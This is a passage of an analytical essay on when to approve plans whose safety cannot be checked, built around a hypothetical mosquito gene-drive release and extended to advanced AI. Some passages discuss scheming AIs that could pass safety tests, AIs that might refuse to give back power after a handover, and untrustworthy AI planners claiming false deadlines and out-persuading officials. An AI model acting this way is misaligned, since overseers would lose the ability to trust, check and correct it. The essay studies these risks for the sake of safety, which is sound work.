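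Häggström argues that developers should have the informed agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching a superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom's paper for never mentioning this. Some forum critics similarly objected to the surgery analogy because a patient chooses whether to have an operation, but most people would have no say in a launch. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever has the right to make it. That is true, but for the same reason an approver can't use his results to show that they have the right to impose the risk on others.

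Another critic pointed out that the model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option horrible, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the first one omits. He also said that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same.

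Others pointed out that a badly designed or controlled AI could leave people alive in misery, which would be worse than death. The ministry's version of the rule can allow for this by counting such an outcome as a loss. If that loss were as large as the gain from a good launch, the acceptable risk would be half what Binder's rule gives.

Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that powerful people may take literally. A forum critic predicted that people would quote the paper without its qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

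### From superintelligence to a single plan

Any approver waiting for a plan to become safer can use the stopping rule, but the numbers will usually be very different from those for superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would prevent nearly all deaths, so every death during the delay counts against waiting. The mosquito release would prevent only deaths from malaria, so the ministry should leave heart disease and road accidents out of the background hazard. They will kill just as many people whether or not it releases the mosquitoes.

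Each person who dies during the delay also loses fewer years of life. Someone who dies of malaria the day before a release loses the rest of an ordinary lifetime, while in the superintelligence model someone who dies the day before the launch misses about 1,400 years. The malaria death is still a terrible loss, but a much smaller one to weigh against the harm a bad plan might do.

The benefit lost if the ministry waits a year depends partly on what would happen without the plan. If a vaccine were certain to end malaria in 20 years anyway, the first year of delay would forfeit about a twentieth of the release's benefit. If the vaccine were 10 years away, the first year would forfeit about a tenth, and each further year would forfeit a larger share of what remained.

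While it waits, the ministry can also keep handing out bed nets, spraying houses and treating the sick. If temporary measures like these prevented half of the malaria deaths during the delay, the loss from waiting would fall from 10 percent a year to 5 percent, and the best time to release the mosquitoes would move from about 3.9 years away to about 5.7. When the ministry estimates the harm from delay, it should include what it spends on these measures but leave out the deaths they could prevent.

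Critics on the forum made a similar point about superintelligence, complaining that Bostrom works out what would happen if other research cut death rates but never estimates how likely that is. The objection is stronger for a single plan, because an approver can often name the alternatives and find out what they cost.

This advantage disappears if approvers delay every plan. A ministry can hold back one risky malaria plan while others go ahead, but if it also holds back the vaccine, the new drugs and the better nets, the losses add up and nothing is left to reduce them. A general policy of long delays for AI-generated plans would be closer to delaying superintelligence itself, and the approver would have to count the losses from everything the policy held up.

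The argument for pausing briefly once the system is finished applies to most plans from the start. The ministry already has the complete plan, so its researchers can begin with the checks that are quickest and most likely to find a serious fault. Their early progress may be much faster than they can sustain, so the ministry should not assume that a risk that halved in the first six months will halve again in the next six.

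The ministry may also be able to ask for consent. Its officials can visit the villages around a release site, explain the risks and accept a refusal, whereas nobody has a practical way to consult everyone on Earth about a superintelligence. If the mosquitoes could cross a border, the officials would have to ask more widely, since people on the other side would share the risk and might have no malaria to prevent.

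## What if the opportunity closes or a rival moves first?

In the example so far, the ministry could wait as long as it liked and still release the mosquitoes. But opportunities often expire. A neighbouring country might withdraw its consent, a donor might spend the money elsewhere, or the wild mosquitoes might evolve so that the gene drive no longer spreads.

Suppose the ministry has a chance q of losing the opportunity during the year it waits for the imperfect verifier. If it loses the opportunity, it gets 0, the same as if it had refused. Waiting is therefore worth 54 × (1 − q), compared with 20 for releasing the mosquitoes now. Waiting is better until q reaches about 63 percent, which is equivalent to a risk of roughly 8 percent a month.

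Waiting might instead cause a harm that is certain, such as the cost of keeping a field team and a colony of insects ready. The ministry should accept up to 34 of such harm, the difference between 54 and 20. It should not count the year's malaria deaths again, because the 54 already accounts for them. If there is also a 30 percent chance of losing the opportunity, waiting is worth 37.8, and the ministry should accept at most 17.8 of such harm.

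| Chance the plan is good | Release now | Wait for the verifier | Highest acceptable chance of losing the opportunity | Highest acceptable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −20 | 40.5 | Any | 40.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 54 | 63% | 34 |
| 85% | 40 | 60.8 | 34% | 20.8 |
| 90% | 60 | 67.5 | 11% | 7.5 |
| 95% | 80 | 74.3 | Release now | Release now |

The limits fall quickly because the more confident the ministry is, the less it gains from the check. At 70 percent confidence, a release today would lose 20 on average, so the ministry should not make it even if the opportunity is almost sure to vanish. A deadline can justify an early release only if that release would gain on average.

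The longer the ministry waits, the more likely it is to lose the opportunity. If the verifier were three years away, waiting would be worth about 44 if there were no risk of losing the opportunity. The ministry should then wait only if that risk was below about 23 percent a year.

### A rival with a worse plan

If a rival takes the opportunity, the ministry also bears the consequences of the rival's actions. Suppose a company intends to release its own gene-drive mosquitoes in the region unless the ministry acts first. If the company's plan is as good as the ministry's, its release is also worth 20 on average. The ministry then has no reason to hurry, because even if the company releases first, the result is about as good as acting now.

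If the company's plan has only a 50 percent chance of being good, its release is worth −100 on average. The ministry should then act now if the company has more than about a 22 percent chance of moving first.

This argument works only if acting first stops the rival. If the company would release its insects anyway, the ministry can't prevent that harm by hurrying. A hasty release might even prompt the company to move sooner.

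### A limit on risk and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that a technology will stay safe and that a rival won't take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out when a regulator could keep both promises for the most advanced AI. The first promise is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is a deadline that allows each stage of development to arrive at most a set number of months late. That number represents the lead over the rival, and the model includes nothing else about the rival.

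In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable and doing safety research. *State hazard* is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger AI whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the company advances, however long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion:

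monthly hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current AI, k is the step hazard per unit of added capability, v is how fast capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

In this model, going slower makes people safer only if researchers use the extra time to learn. The company still takes every step, and it spends more months with each dangerous AI along the way. One rule that Gan examines restricts computing power for capability research, which delays the finish by a year. If safety research achieved nothing, that rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

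Gan's main example uses figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Those figures assume that, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader has about 30 months (18 + 12).

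Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final AI would be about 57 times the combined ceiling, so it would have to be halved almost six times to reach that ceiling. Even with all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes about three months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.

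That is less than 30 months, but it depends on the unknown productivity of safety research. Gan chose a value that fits another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. If the true productivity were less than 57 percent of this value, the work would take more than 30 months and no rule could satisfy both promises.

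The 17.2 months also leave no computing power for developing the final AI, so Gan describes a policy that includes development. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive nothing until the 30 months are over and lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of safety research at the start would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent.

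The monthly ceiling alone does not keep the total risk low. If the combined hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent. The policy leaves much less risk because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

The timing of the pause can also matter. In the main example, a year's pause for safety research works best at the start, because what the company learns then protects every later system. If research on stronger AI were three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to start the pause would be about nine months in. A pause can come too late if the current AI is so dangerous that using it for another month adds more risk than research removes.

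Gan stresses that the scenario's inputs are judgements, not estimates from data. He points out that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are only 5 to 10 percent. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. The year's lead may not be fixed. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing US companies would slow China too.

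The ministry can compare its research with its deadline in the same way. When researchers were reducing the risk of the release by 30 percent a year, the ministry did best to wait about 3.9 years, until the risk was about 6 percent. If the opportunity will certainly close after two years, the risk will be about 11 percent by then. That is more than the ministry would accept if it had longer, but less than the 25 percent it can accept when there is no later chance. It should wait the two years and then release the mosquitoes, which is worth about 46 in today's terms, compared with 20 for releasing them now.

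### When nobody can buy more time

The ministry could always refuse the release and get 0, but in a race to build powerful AI, holding back might be much worse than that. Suppose refusing is worth −200 because a careless rival would probably go ahead. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, the now-or-never threshold falls from 75 percent to 25 percent, so an approver could be right to accept a plan that will probably fail.

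Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, considers full deference, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. If developers are in a great rush and can't get more time, he thinks their best option is probably to defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. He doesn't defend this view in the post, and he adds that a rushed handover carries huge risks and that getting more time would be far better.

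He prefers the least capable AIs that can do the job because they are easier to oversee and less likely to be *scheming*, or hiding bad intentions while pretending to cooperate. Even an AI no cleverer than a top human expert might work more than 30 times as quickly, and developers would gain little from more speed if people still needed months to prepare the handover.

Deference will go well only if the AIs aren't scheming, have good judgement, and do honest, careful work even on vague problems where nobody can check the answer. Greenblatt wants developers to test for this, but a scheming AI could pass the tests, so most of his post assumes somebody has already dealt with scheming.

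If the AIs start out good enough, he guesses that they have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead, though he puts a question mark after the figure. The figure doesn't include the chance that the AIs start out badly. If the chance of a good start were only 60 percent, and a bad start always ended in failure, a 90 percent chance after a good start would mean a 54 percent chance of success overall.

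Greenblatt also wants to preserve option value after the handover by having the AIs follow orders from a group of people, be honest with them and let them change the AIs' instructions. The AIs would make most of the urgent decisions, but people would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The arrangement works only if the AIs keep obeying, since by then nobody could force them to.

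### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Handing over trust means putting AI systems in a position to do serious harm and relying on them not to. Handing over decisions means letting them choose what to do, even if a person still formally approves their choices. A programmer who uses AI-written code without being able to find deliberately hidden flaws has handed over trust, and one who also accepts every design choice the AI makes has handed over decisions as well.

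When the ministry approves a plan it cannot verify, it is trusting the planner not to have hidden a fault, but it still decides whether to release the mosquitoes. If officials approve every plan because the planner has always talked them out of their objections, they are letting the planner decide.

People can have good reasons to do one without the other. Officials might be certain that a planner would never deceive them and still not want it to choose between treatments for children and treatments for the old. Both kinds of handover also come in degrees. A company's staff could ruin it if they all decided to, but its owners have not given up control, because laws, contracts and rival employees protect them.

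Supporters of handing over to AIs early point out that developers can use their lead over rivals to build a more capable AI, test the one they have, or let it work on the dangers ahead. If a rival were three months from building something dangerous, and human researchers would need 25 years to prepare for it, AIs would have to do the work 100 times as fast. They might manage that by thinking faster and working in large numbers, but not if people had to understand and approve each step.

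Delay can then make things worse. If developers spend two of the three months building a better AI, that AI has one month to do the same work and must be 300 times as fast as people. The developers may decide they need an even more capable AI, which takes even longer to build and may be better at scheming. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt worries that companies will fall into this pattern because handing over to AIs sounds more frightening than training more powerful ones.

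### Haste can be the irreversible mistake

A handover may be harder to undo than anything else the developers could do, because AIs that want to keep power could stop people from taking it back. It also gives up the chance that the problem will be solved another way, such as the rival failing, a government intervening or the companies agreeing to slow down. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that something will make a rushed handover unnecessary, waiting five more months gives about a 23 percent chance of avoiding it.

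The case for early handover also assumes that more capable AIs are more likely to scheme, which may be false. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that AIs that take over the safety work still need time to do it. Developers who hand over early to give the AIs more time would lose that benefit if they then told the AIs to go as fast as possible.

An agreement to slow down would help everyone who is hurrying only because others are. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

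Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, which would make it easier for each company to believe that the others were keeping their promises. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. But he insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, so his proposal still limits how long any delay could last.

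The response to Amodei's call for a slowdown was mixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also admit outside evaluators. But Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Altman had told staff he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and that Amodei conceded a global agreement would be much harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

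An agreement can be worth seeking even if it is unlikely. Suppose that if the ministry waits, there is a 70 percent chance that another country will take the opportunity first, with a result no better or worse than if nobody had used it. Waiting is then worth about 16 and releasing the mosquitoes now is worth 20, so the ministry should release them now. But suppose a quick round of talks has a 40 percent chance of cutting that risk to 10 percent, and the ministry can still release the mosquitoes if the talks fail. Trying the talks first is then worth about 31.

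In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. Many deadlines also depend on what people do, so an approver who treats a rival's schedule as fixed may miss a chance to change it.

### Who says that time is short?

People who warn that time is short may also gain from being believed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei could still be right, so governments need evidence about the pace of AI that doesn't come only from the companies.

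The problem is worse when the planner supplies the deadline. If the ministry can't check whether the plan is good, it may not be able to check whether the opportunity will close by Friday either. A planner trying to get a flawed plan approved before anyone finds the flaw has an obvious reason to claim that time is short.

Suppose one plan in ten has a real deadline of this kind. A trustworthy planner claims a deadline only when it is real, while an untrustworthy one always claims one. The ministry starts with an 80 percent chance that the planner is trustworthy. After hearing the claim, it should lower that to about 29 percent, because most such claims would come from untrustworthy planners. Its confidence in the plan falls from 80 percent to about 41 percent under the earlier formula, which derives that confidence from trust in the planner. The chance that the deadline is real rises from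 10 percent to about 36 percent, but the ministry now has much less reason to want the plan.

If another source confirms the deadline, the ministry's trust in the planner returns to 80 percent, because both kinds of planner would have reported a real deadline. If the ministry then has a 90 percent chance of losing the opportunity by waiting, it should release the mosquitoes now. So the ministry needs to check the deadline before deciding, even if it can't check the plan.

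It should not rely on a conversation with the planner to do this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 written conversations. In the first, AI systems shifted people's views on British policy questions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, shifted views by about 8 points. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

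The AI systems seemed to win by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and people largely could not tell which were accurate. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

AI's effect also faded, from about 13 points to 2 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. An approver could therefore limit how much the planner writes and wait between its presentation and the decision, but a claimed deadline would shorten that wait. Most participants were members of the public talking with a stranger online, so expert officials might resist persuasion better. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the topic, but it didn't disappear.

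### Ways to test a deadline

The ministry can test a deadline without understanding the whole plan:

- Ask what the planner expects to see before the opportunity closes, then send someone to look. If wild mosquitoes are becoming resistant to the gene drive, field samples should show it.
- Give the underlying data to outside experts, but not the planner's argument or its date, and ask them how long the opportunity will last.
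- Put the same question to an AI system that a different developer trained, ideally on different data, without mentioning the proposed release.
- Compare the planner's earlier deadlines with what happened when people missed them.
- Contact the rival, or look for signs that it is preparing, such as permits, orders for equipment and new staff.
- Ask what it would cost to keep the opportunity open. The ministry should be willing to pay up to 34 for a guarantee that lasts until the verifier is ready, because that would make waiting worth 54 instead of leaving it with an immediate release worth 20.

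Some of these checks take only a few days. If the planner's claim is the only evidence that there isn't time for any of them, the ministry's confidence in the plan remains about 41 percent. That is well below the 75 percent it needs for a now-or-never decision, so the ministry should let the deadline pass.

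## What do precautionary principles add to weighing costs and benefits?

So far the ministry has weighed the gain from a good release against the loss from a bad one, according to how likely each is. Many governments also follow a *precautionary principle*, a rule for protecting people or the environment from serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Part of the motive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that regulators often ignored dangers such as asbestos until there was proof, when it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

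The precautionary principle has many versions, and they can lead to different decisions. In the examples below, the ministry must decide now or never unless the example includes an option to wait.

### Uncertainty is no excuse

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

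Suppose some biologists fear that bats will starve after the mosquito release, but nobody has proved it. If the ministry counts a 20 percent chance of losing 300, it values the release at 20. An official who treated unproven harm as zero would value it at 80. Principle 15 rules out the official's reasoning, but it doesn't tell the ministry whether to release the mosquitoes. The ministry has already counted the possible loss, so it isn't using uncertainty as an excuse, and the words "cost-effective" mean that it still has to compare costs.

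Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has called weak versions like this trivial because everyone already follows them. Defenders reply that people have often cited a lack of proof as an argument against regulation, and the rule excludes that argument. As written, though, it covers harm to the bats but not to the children who might die of malaria. A version that covered health would also stop officials from rejecting the release merely because its benefits were uncertain.

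### The proponent must show that it is safe

The Science and Environmental Health Network's 1998 *Wingspread Statement*, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, went further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, not on the public. It also called for decisions to be open and democratic, to include the people affected, and to consider every alternative, including no action.

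Under this rule, whoever proposes the release would have to show that it is safe. This usually means proving safety to some threshold, which answers critics who object that nobody can prove anything completely safe. The Wingspread group didn't give a threshold. The ministry's 80 percent confidence would meet a threshold of 75 percent but not one of 90 percent, so the ministry needs another way to choose the number before it can use the rule.

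The burden of proof can also change how much evidence people collect. Suppose a company owns the gene drive and makes money only from a release. If regulators will approve the plan at 80 percent confidence, the company has no reason to use the verifier from the earlier examples, because the plan has a 24 percent chance of failing the verifier's test. If they require 90 percent, the company needs the test, and a pass would raise confidence to about 95 percent.

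When an AI produces the plan, it may also supply much of the proponent's evidence. A persuasive argument that nobody can check should not meet the burden of proof, or a precautionary rule would favour planners that are good at arguing.

### Avoid the worst case

A stricter approach, known as *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of a release is −300 and the worst result of refusing is 0, so under maximin the ministry should refuse. Because maximin doesn't take probabilities into account, this would hold even if the plan were 99.9 percent likely to be good.

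Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face outcomes they find unacceptable. In 2006 he added that the bad outcomes must be realistic.

Gardiner argued that climate change meets these conditions. Some of its possible effects are catastrophic and have unknown probabilities, while stabilising emissions was estimated to cost about 2 percent of world output. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that a loss of that size would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

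Gardiner's principle applies only when the decision maker cares little about the possible gains, so it doesn't cover the mosquito release. The ministry may doubt its 80 percent estimate and find a ruined ecosystem unacceptable, but it cares a great deal about saving people from malaria. It therefore has to decide some other way. If the mosquitoes were only a nuisance, the principle would apply and the ministry should refuse the release. Weighing costs and benefits would usually lead to the same decision. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 300, the ministry would have to be about 99.7 percent confident to go ahead.

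AI-generated plans that promise large benefits will often fail Gardiner's condition that people care little about the potential gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this as caring little about the gains *relative to* the possible loss. On that interpretation, a plan with large benefits can still meet the condition if it risks something so bad that no gain could make up for it.

Different definitions of precaution can also lead to opposite actions. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. He assigns −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the chemical's harm to land animals. The lake might die even with the chemical, so the worst result of adding it is −17, compared with −12 for doing nothing. Under maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, one would do nothing.

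Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. Adding the chemical leads to a regret of 5 if it turns out to be unnecessary or useless, while doing nothing leads to a regret of 7 if the chemical would have saved the lake, so minimax regret means adding it. Both rules mean refusing the mosquito release, but if the gain were 400 instead of 100, minimax regret would mean going ahead.

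*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures what people mean by precaution in the central cases. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that it says fit people's intuitions better, and argues that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong on a single scale.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle should be rejected because they lead "in no direction at all." If the ministry may not choose any option that could cause serious harm, it can't release the mosquitoes, because they might damage the ecosystem. It can't refuse to release them either, because people will die of malaria. Spraying more insecticide and waiting for a verifier also carry risks.

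Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of these risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they often assume nature is safe. They also focus too much on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and fail to trace the wider effects of a regulation. A minister might picture dead bats after a release while treating another year of malaria as normal.

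Sunstein agrees that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a disaster that is unlikely. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. Under the first, if a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case if an outcome could be catastrophic.

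The precautionary principle for irreversible harm amounts to accepting the losses from waiting in exchange for the option value of delay. The ministry would do this by postponing the release, while keeping it available, until the verifier is ready.

Sunstein's principle for catastrophes rests partly on the claim that people underestimate the expected harm from very large losses. A ministry that does its cost-benefit analysis correctly will already count that harm. His other reason is that the probabilities may be unknown, which is harder for ordinary cost-benefit analysis to handle.

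Option value also doesn't cover every concern about irreversible harm. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the idea that some losses are unique. Waiting for a verifier protects the ministry's flexibility, but the ministry still needs another way to judge how much the last population of a bat species is worth.

### Which risks count, and how much precaution?

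Defenders of precaution reply that few people hold the version Sunstein attacks. Most versions apply only to serious harms, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. If one option might cause a rash and the other an epidemic, these versions rule out only the second.

Many philosophers also exclude far-fetched dangers. Under this limit, the ministry doesn't have to take precautions against mosquitoes becoming intelligent. Hopster notes that the limit has several names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement".

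Approvers may not understand an unverifiable plan well enough to know which of its dangers are far-fetched. Small risks also add up. If the ministry ignored every danger with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, a plan with 1,000 independent dangers just below that limit would still have almost a 10 percent chance of causing at least one.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes that precautions should be *proportionate*. By this he means that a precautionary principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution, and that people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. He would have regulators set a safety target, then require only as much evidence of harm as the principle needs to stay consistent.

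Suppose the ministry aims to avoid any event that kills 10,000 people and acts on any scientifically plausible danger. If the release might kill that many by disrupting the food supply, the rule recommends a ban. But if malaria would kill that many without the release, the rule also recommends against a ban. Demanding stronger evidence wouldn't help, because the evidence that malaria kills people is much stronger than the evidence that the release would.

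The ministry could meet Steel's test with a precaution that reduces both dangers, such as distributing more bed nets while researchers work on a gene drive that spreads less far. If the nets couldn't prevent enough deaths, the ministry would need a different target or plan. So proportionality prevents paralysis only when some precaution doesn't cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

### Does the prospect of learning favour caution?

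Economists have tried to derive precaution from ordinary rational choice. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich identify three effects that may support precaution: irreversibility, a precautionary effect that depends on people's attitudes to risk, and a dislike of unknown probabilities.

The earlier calculations showed how irreversibility can favour waiting when people expect to learn. Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) showed that the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. In his model, people decide how much to do now, learn something, and then decide again.

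His test is based on how doing slightly more today would change the best result people could still achieve later. That change depends on what they come to believe. If its graph against their beliefs curves downwards (is concave), better information is a reason to do less now, and if it curves upwards (is convex), better information is a reason to do more. The test is inconclusive for problems that fit neither case.

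When the choice is all or nothing, a ministry that waits can still release the mosquitoes later, but one that releases them cannot undo it. The prospect of learning more can therefore only strengthen the case for waiting. Its effect is less obvious when people can choose how much risk to take at each stage.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied people who consume something that might cause damage later. They found that scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is larger than twice absolute risk aversion:

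P > 2A, where A = −u″/u′ and P = −u‴/u″

Here u is the value people get from consumption, and the primes mark its successive derivatives. Risk aversion, A, measures how much people dislike a risk to their consumption. Prudence, P, measures how strongly a future risk makes them hold something back today. The condition is that P must be more than twice A.

Economists often assume that *relative risk aversion*, which is A multiplied by consumption, is constant. If this constant is γ, prudence multiplied by consumption equals γ + 1, so the condition holds only when γ is less than 1. Climate economists often assume that γ is between 1 and 2, where the condition fails.

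A simpler, invented example shows why attitudes to risk matter. A village has 100 sacks of grain to eat now or plant for next year. One of its four fields is fertile and returns four sacks for each one planted, while the others return nothing. The villagers don't know which field is fertile, so without a soil test they spread the seed evenly and get back one sack for each one planted. A test would let them plant only the fertile field and get back four.

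If the villagers value both years equally and expect no test, they keep 50 sacks for planting. If they expect a test before planting, the number depends on γ, their risk aversion. They keep 80 sacks if γ is 0.5, 50 if it is 1, and 33 if it is 2. Expecting the test gives them a reason to store more, because each stored sack becomes more useful, and a reason to eat more now, because they will have more to eat next year. More risk-averse villagers more strongly dislike having much less one year than the next, so they eat more now.

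### Irreversible losses on both sides

Precautions can themselves be irreversible. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a country that builds clean power stations can't get its money back if climate change turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. Charles Kolstad's 1996 work on climate policy examined both kinds of irreversibility.

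Suppose a country can build a clean power station for 60, and there is a 50 percent chance that climate change will be severe enough to justify it. If the country waits ten years to learn how severe climate change is, it has a 50 percent chance of saving the 60, which is worth 30 on average. But if climate change is severe, the country's emissions during those ten years will do permanent damage. If that damage is 80, the average loss from waiting is 40, which is more than the 30 saved, so the country should build now. If the damage is only 40, the average loss is 20 and the country should wait.

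The persistence of greenhouse gases doesn't alone mean that the prospect of learning favours early cuts. A country that emits slightly too much now can make up for it by emitting less later. It can't fully make up for it only if it would later want less gas in the atmosphere than it could reach by stopping all emissions. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) showed that Epstein's general conditions don't settle the question for a simple model of global warming. It also showed that learning favours lower emissions today if the country would run into the limit of zero emissions later even without learning anything.

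An approver also has to look for irreversible losses from both approving and refusing. If the ministry counted only the permanent harm from a bad release, it would calculate an average loss of 60 and refuse. But a permanent refusal gives up an average benefit of 80, much of it in lives that nobody can bring back. A year's delay gives up only a tenth of that benefit, so the ministry should not treat waiting and refusing as equal losses.

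### Precaution and advanced AI

Some recent proposals on AI resemble the Wingspread rule. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban puts the burden of proof on developers and gives the public a say, as the Wingspread group wanted. Häggström similarly demands that most of the world's population agree before a launch.

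Kaur's rule for releasing AI models also puts a burden of proof on the developer, but the regulator works out the required confidence from how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. That makes her rule easier to apply and to challenge, because a critic can dispute that comparison.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic measures based on a fear of uncontrollable superintelligence and prefer measures that help society withstand many kinds of harm. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would concentrate power and make society less resilient. This is a form of Sunstein's objection, since it points to risks that the precaution would create. In his comparison with surgery, Bostrom also counts the deaths that would continue without superintelligence.

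Gardiner's conditions help explain why the two sides disagree. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, people who care mainly about those alive today may have a great deal to lose from delay, and so may not meet the condition of caring little about the gain. The condition is easier to meet for people who also count many future generations, because a delay of a few decades loses only a small part of what a safe launch could bring. This supports a delay but not a permanent ban, which would give up the whole benefit.

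Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is the right danger to plan for. A precautionary principle can't settle that dispute by itself, because people first have to decide which dangers are realistic.

### When does a precautionary principle change the decision?

The table applies several rules to a now-or-never mosquito release. In the last column, the ministry thinks the plan has a 70 to 90 percent chance of being good but can't narrow the range.

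| Rule | 80% sure | 99% sure | Somewhere from 70% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the averages, using the middle of any range | Release | Release | Release |
| Require the proponent to show 90% | Refuse | Release | Refuse |
| Use the lowest probability in the range | Release | Release | Refuse |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Requiring 90 percent confidence has the same effect on this decision as tripling the loss from 300 to 900. If the ministry believes the loss is that large, it should put 900 in the calculation, where others can question it. A burden of proof adds something that a larger loss figure would not when it makes the proponent collect evidence that no one would otherwise have collected.

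Unknown probabilities are harder to fit into ordinary weighing. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary because people can treat outcomes with unknown probabilities as equally likely and choose the option with the best average. But that average depends on how they describe the outcomes. Suppose a good release is worth 500 and a bad one is still worth −300. If the ministry lists the outcomes as "good" and "bad", the release averages +100. If it splits "bad" into "bad for bats" and "bad for fish", the average falls to about −33, even though nothing about the mosquitoes has changed.

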